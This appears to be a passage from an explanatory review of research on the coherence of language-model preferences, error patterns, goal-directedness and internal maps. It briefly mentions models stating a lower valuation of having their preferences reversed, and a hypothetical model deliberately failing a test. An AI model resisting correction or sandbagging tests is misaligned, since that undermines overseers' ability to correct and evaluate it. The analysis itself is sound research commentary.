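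The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also had fewer preference cycles, which make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight ways to answer three pairwise questions are circular.

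Higher-scoring models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This is a stated preference, though, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes.

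*Utility Engineering* describes coherence as emerging "with scale", but its charts mostly plot coherence against MMLU scores across many model families. Some of the trend could also come from weak models whose answers barely depend on the content of the options. A model that always answers "A" would appear to choose each outcome half the time once its answers are averaged over both orders of the options. If we then sample its preferences from these probabilities, a quarter of the triples of outcomes will form cycles.

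*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the test with choices that had consequences. Twenty models from 10 providers chose between pairs of tasks, and each model had to start on the task it chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general capability index (correlation −0.67).

The trend weakened when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favored whichever option came first or second. For the 14 remaining models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was −0.43 and not statistically significant. For occupational tasks, such as those of an engineer or an estate agent, the correlation after a similar exclusion was −0.25, which was also not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That makes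 sense for judging whether a trader could exploit a model, but a habit of picking the first option reveals little about what the model values.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of size, because reasoning could explain part of the trend. The six least capable models all ran without a reasoning stage, while the six most capable either always used one or could skip it.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models a computer and web search but no task. More capable models made more tool calls and explored more topics. This is one of the few measurements of what models do when the user gives them no goal, but each session lasted at most ten turns, too few to reveal a lasting aim.

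*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) describes a test that gave less favourable results. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer a slightly improved version of A to B. A model that instead prefers B to the improved A, but prefers the improved A to the original, has circular preferences.

To look for such switches, Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders". Each has seven versions of one outcome, from worst to best, that differ in a single property, such as the depth of a recession. They compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. The table gives the share of the 3,000 curves that passed.

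| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The first three models are from the GPT-5.4 family, in order of size. The middle one was the most coherent of the three, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

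Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may itself make preferences more coherent. If so, even this comparison within the GPT-5.4 family doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the models differ in training as well as size.

The two methods can disagree even about the same model. Most pairs drawn from 500 unrelated outcomes are far apart in value, so a model with only a rough ranking will order them consistently. The steps of a ladder are much closer together, so the same model may order them inconsistently.

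The ladder test is also very strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. If each of the six steps independently had a 95% chance of going the right way, only 74% of curves would pass, which is about what GPT-5.4 Mini achieved with reasoning. GPT-5.4's 41.3% pass rate without reasoning corresponds to a reversal at about 14% of steps, so a utility function could still predict most of its choices.

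In another respect the test is too easy, because flat curves pass. A model that always prefers the ladder's outcome to the fixed statement has the same win rate at all seven levels, and so does a model that ignores the differences between levels. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had notably flat curves. A separate statistical test found a rising trend in only 58% of its curves with reasoning, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, even though Nano passed the main test far less often. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have raised its score.

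Neither experiment let a model answer that it couldn't compare two outcomes, so some apparent cycles may be gaps in preferences, which Thornley argues are not irrational. The low scores on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree about values, fit this explanation, but there was only one ladder for religion and three for personal freedom.

The evidence suggests only that more capable models tend to contradict themselves less when they choose between very different outcomes. Nobody has shown that extra parameters are the reason. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that tested revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

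### Whether errors follow a pattern

If an AI system pursues the wrong goal, we might expect its mistakes to have something in common. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems are instead more of a "hot mess", whose behavior fits no single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

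error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the model's results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a drone tries four times to land on a mark and lands 1, 3, 1 and 3 metres east of it. The average landing is 2 metres off, so the squared bias is 4. Each landing is 1 metre from that average, so the variance is 1. The total error is 5, and error-incoherence, the variance's share of that error, is 1/5, or 20%. A second drone lands 1 metre west, 3 metres east, 1 metre west and 3 metres east. It misses by the same distances, so its error is also 5. But its average landing is 1 metre off, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is 80%.

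Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Errors were less consistent on questions the models reasoned about for longer. This is partly because such questions are harder, but a model's errors also varied more when it reasoned for longer than usual on the same question, although its accuracy was about the same.

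Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A long chain of reasoning may often mean the model is unsure or has lost its way. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced error-incoherence more, because it lowers variance without changing bias. A system acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its first attempt.

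Qwen3 was the only family of language models that allowed a comparison across sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its error falls from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

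Size had a clearer effect in an experiment with much simpler networks. Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. But the networks were trained on correct examples of each step, while in the test they had to continue from their own imperfect steps. Training that rewards reaching the end, which developers use for long tasks, might teach a network to correct its own errors along the way.

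Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure only weakly supports this, because it compares results with the correct answer rather than with any goal the model may have. For example, a model that always names the same wrong capital city has high bias but may have no goal.

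A model can also have a consistent goal and inconsistent errors. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test by choosing at random among three wrong answers. If error is measured by squared differences between probabilities, as in one version Hägele and colleagues tried, the model's bias term is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3. A third of its error then counts as incoherence, although it achieves its goal every time. Even an ideal agent has to randomise in some games, such as matching pennies.

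A high share of variance also doesn't mean that a system is less of an agent. If the drone landed alternately 1 metre west and 1 metre east of its mark, its error would be 1 and its error-incoherence 100%, but it would be better at reaching its mark than either of the other drones. Both the size of the errors and their consistency matter for predicting accidents.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiments show. Hägele and colleagues believe the correct answers in their tests matched what people wanted from the models. They worry that when developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias will remain as the system improves, while other sources of error shrink. Their experiments therefore leave open the case that concerns people most, in which a system competently pursues an objective its developers should not have given it.

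### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A value of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and a value of 0 means it does no better than chance.

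In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height is slightly wrong, but the model may measure as often as it likes. To find out how well the model could do, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, then simulate the towers it would build with estimates of that quality. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones average 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random towers, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

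Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random actions and irrelevant text. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then proceeded with one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap.

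The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The order was similar in a test of persistence, which recorded whether a model rebuilt a tower after it fell. High ability didn't guarantee high goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build, so its goal-directedness was lower.

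This experiment can't show whether size increases goal-directedness. It compared commercial models from several families, but developers don't publish the models' sizes, and no group of them differed only in size. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but left them out because they often made up the results of their actions. Current models are much more capable than the eight they tested, and may score differently.

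The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks used to measure its abilities. If it doesn't, the test underestimates those abilities and makes the model look more goal-directed than it is. The score concerns only the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early might be following another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside a model by combining behavioral tests with an analysis of its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls, and compared each move with the best available one. The model chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model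 wasn't just favoring one direction.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. An observer who saw only the first test might conclude that the model picks up keys solely to reach its goal.

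Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes identified about 70% of the cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, so these mistakes may reflect false beliefs about the grid. Some mistaken moves would fit the reconstructed grid by chance, however, because several moves are often equally good.

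Other probes could partly predict the model's next moves from its activity. They got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after reasoning, compared with 42% using activity from before. For sequences of five or more moves, they were more accurate using activity from before reasoning, though they rarely got the whole sequence right. Reasoning may have shifted the model from a rough plan towards its next step.

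A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check whether the model used what the probe found, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, while changing all the layers at once did, but only at certain points in the text, so it is still unclear how the model uses its map. They studied only one model. To find out whether larger models have more accurate maps or longer plans, someone would have to repeat the analysis on models of several sizes with the same training.
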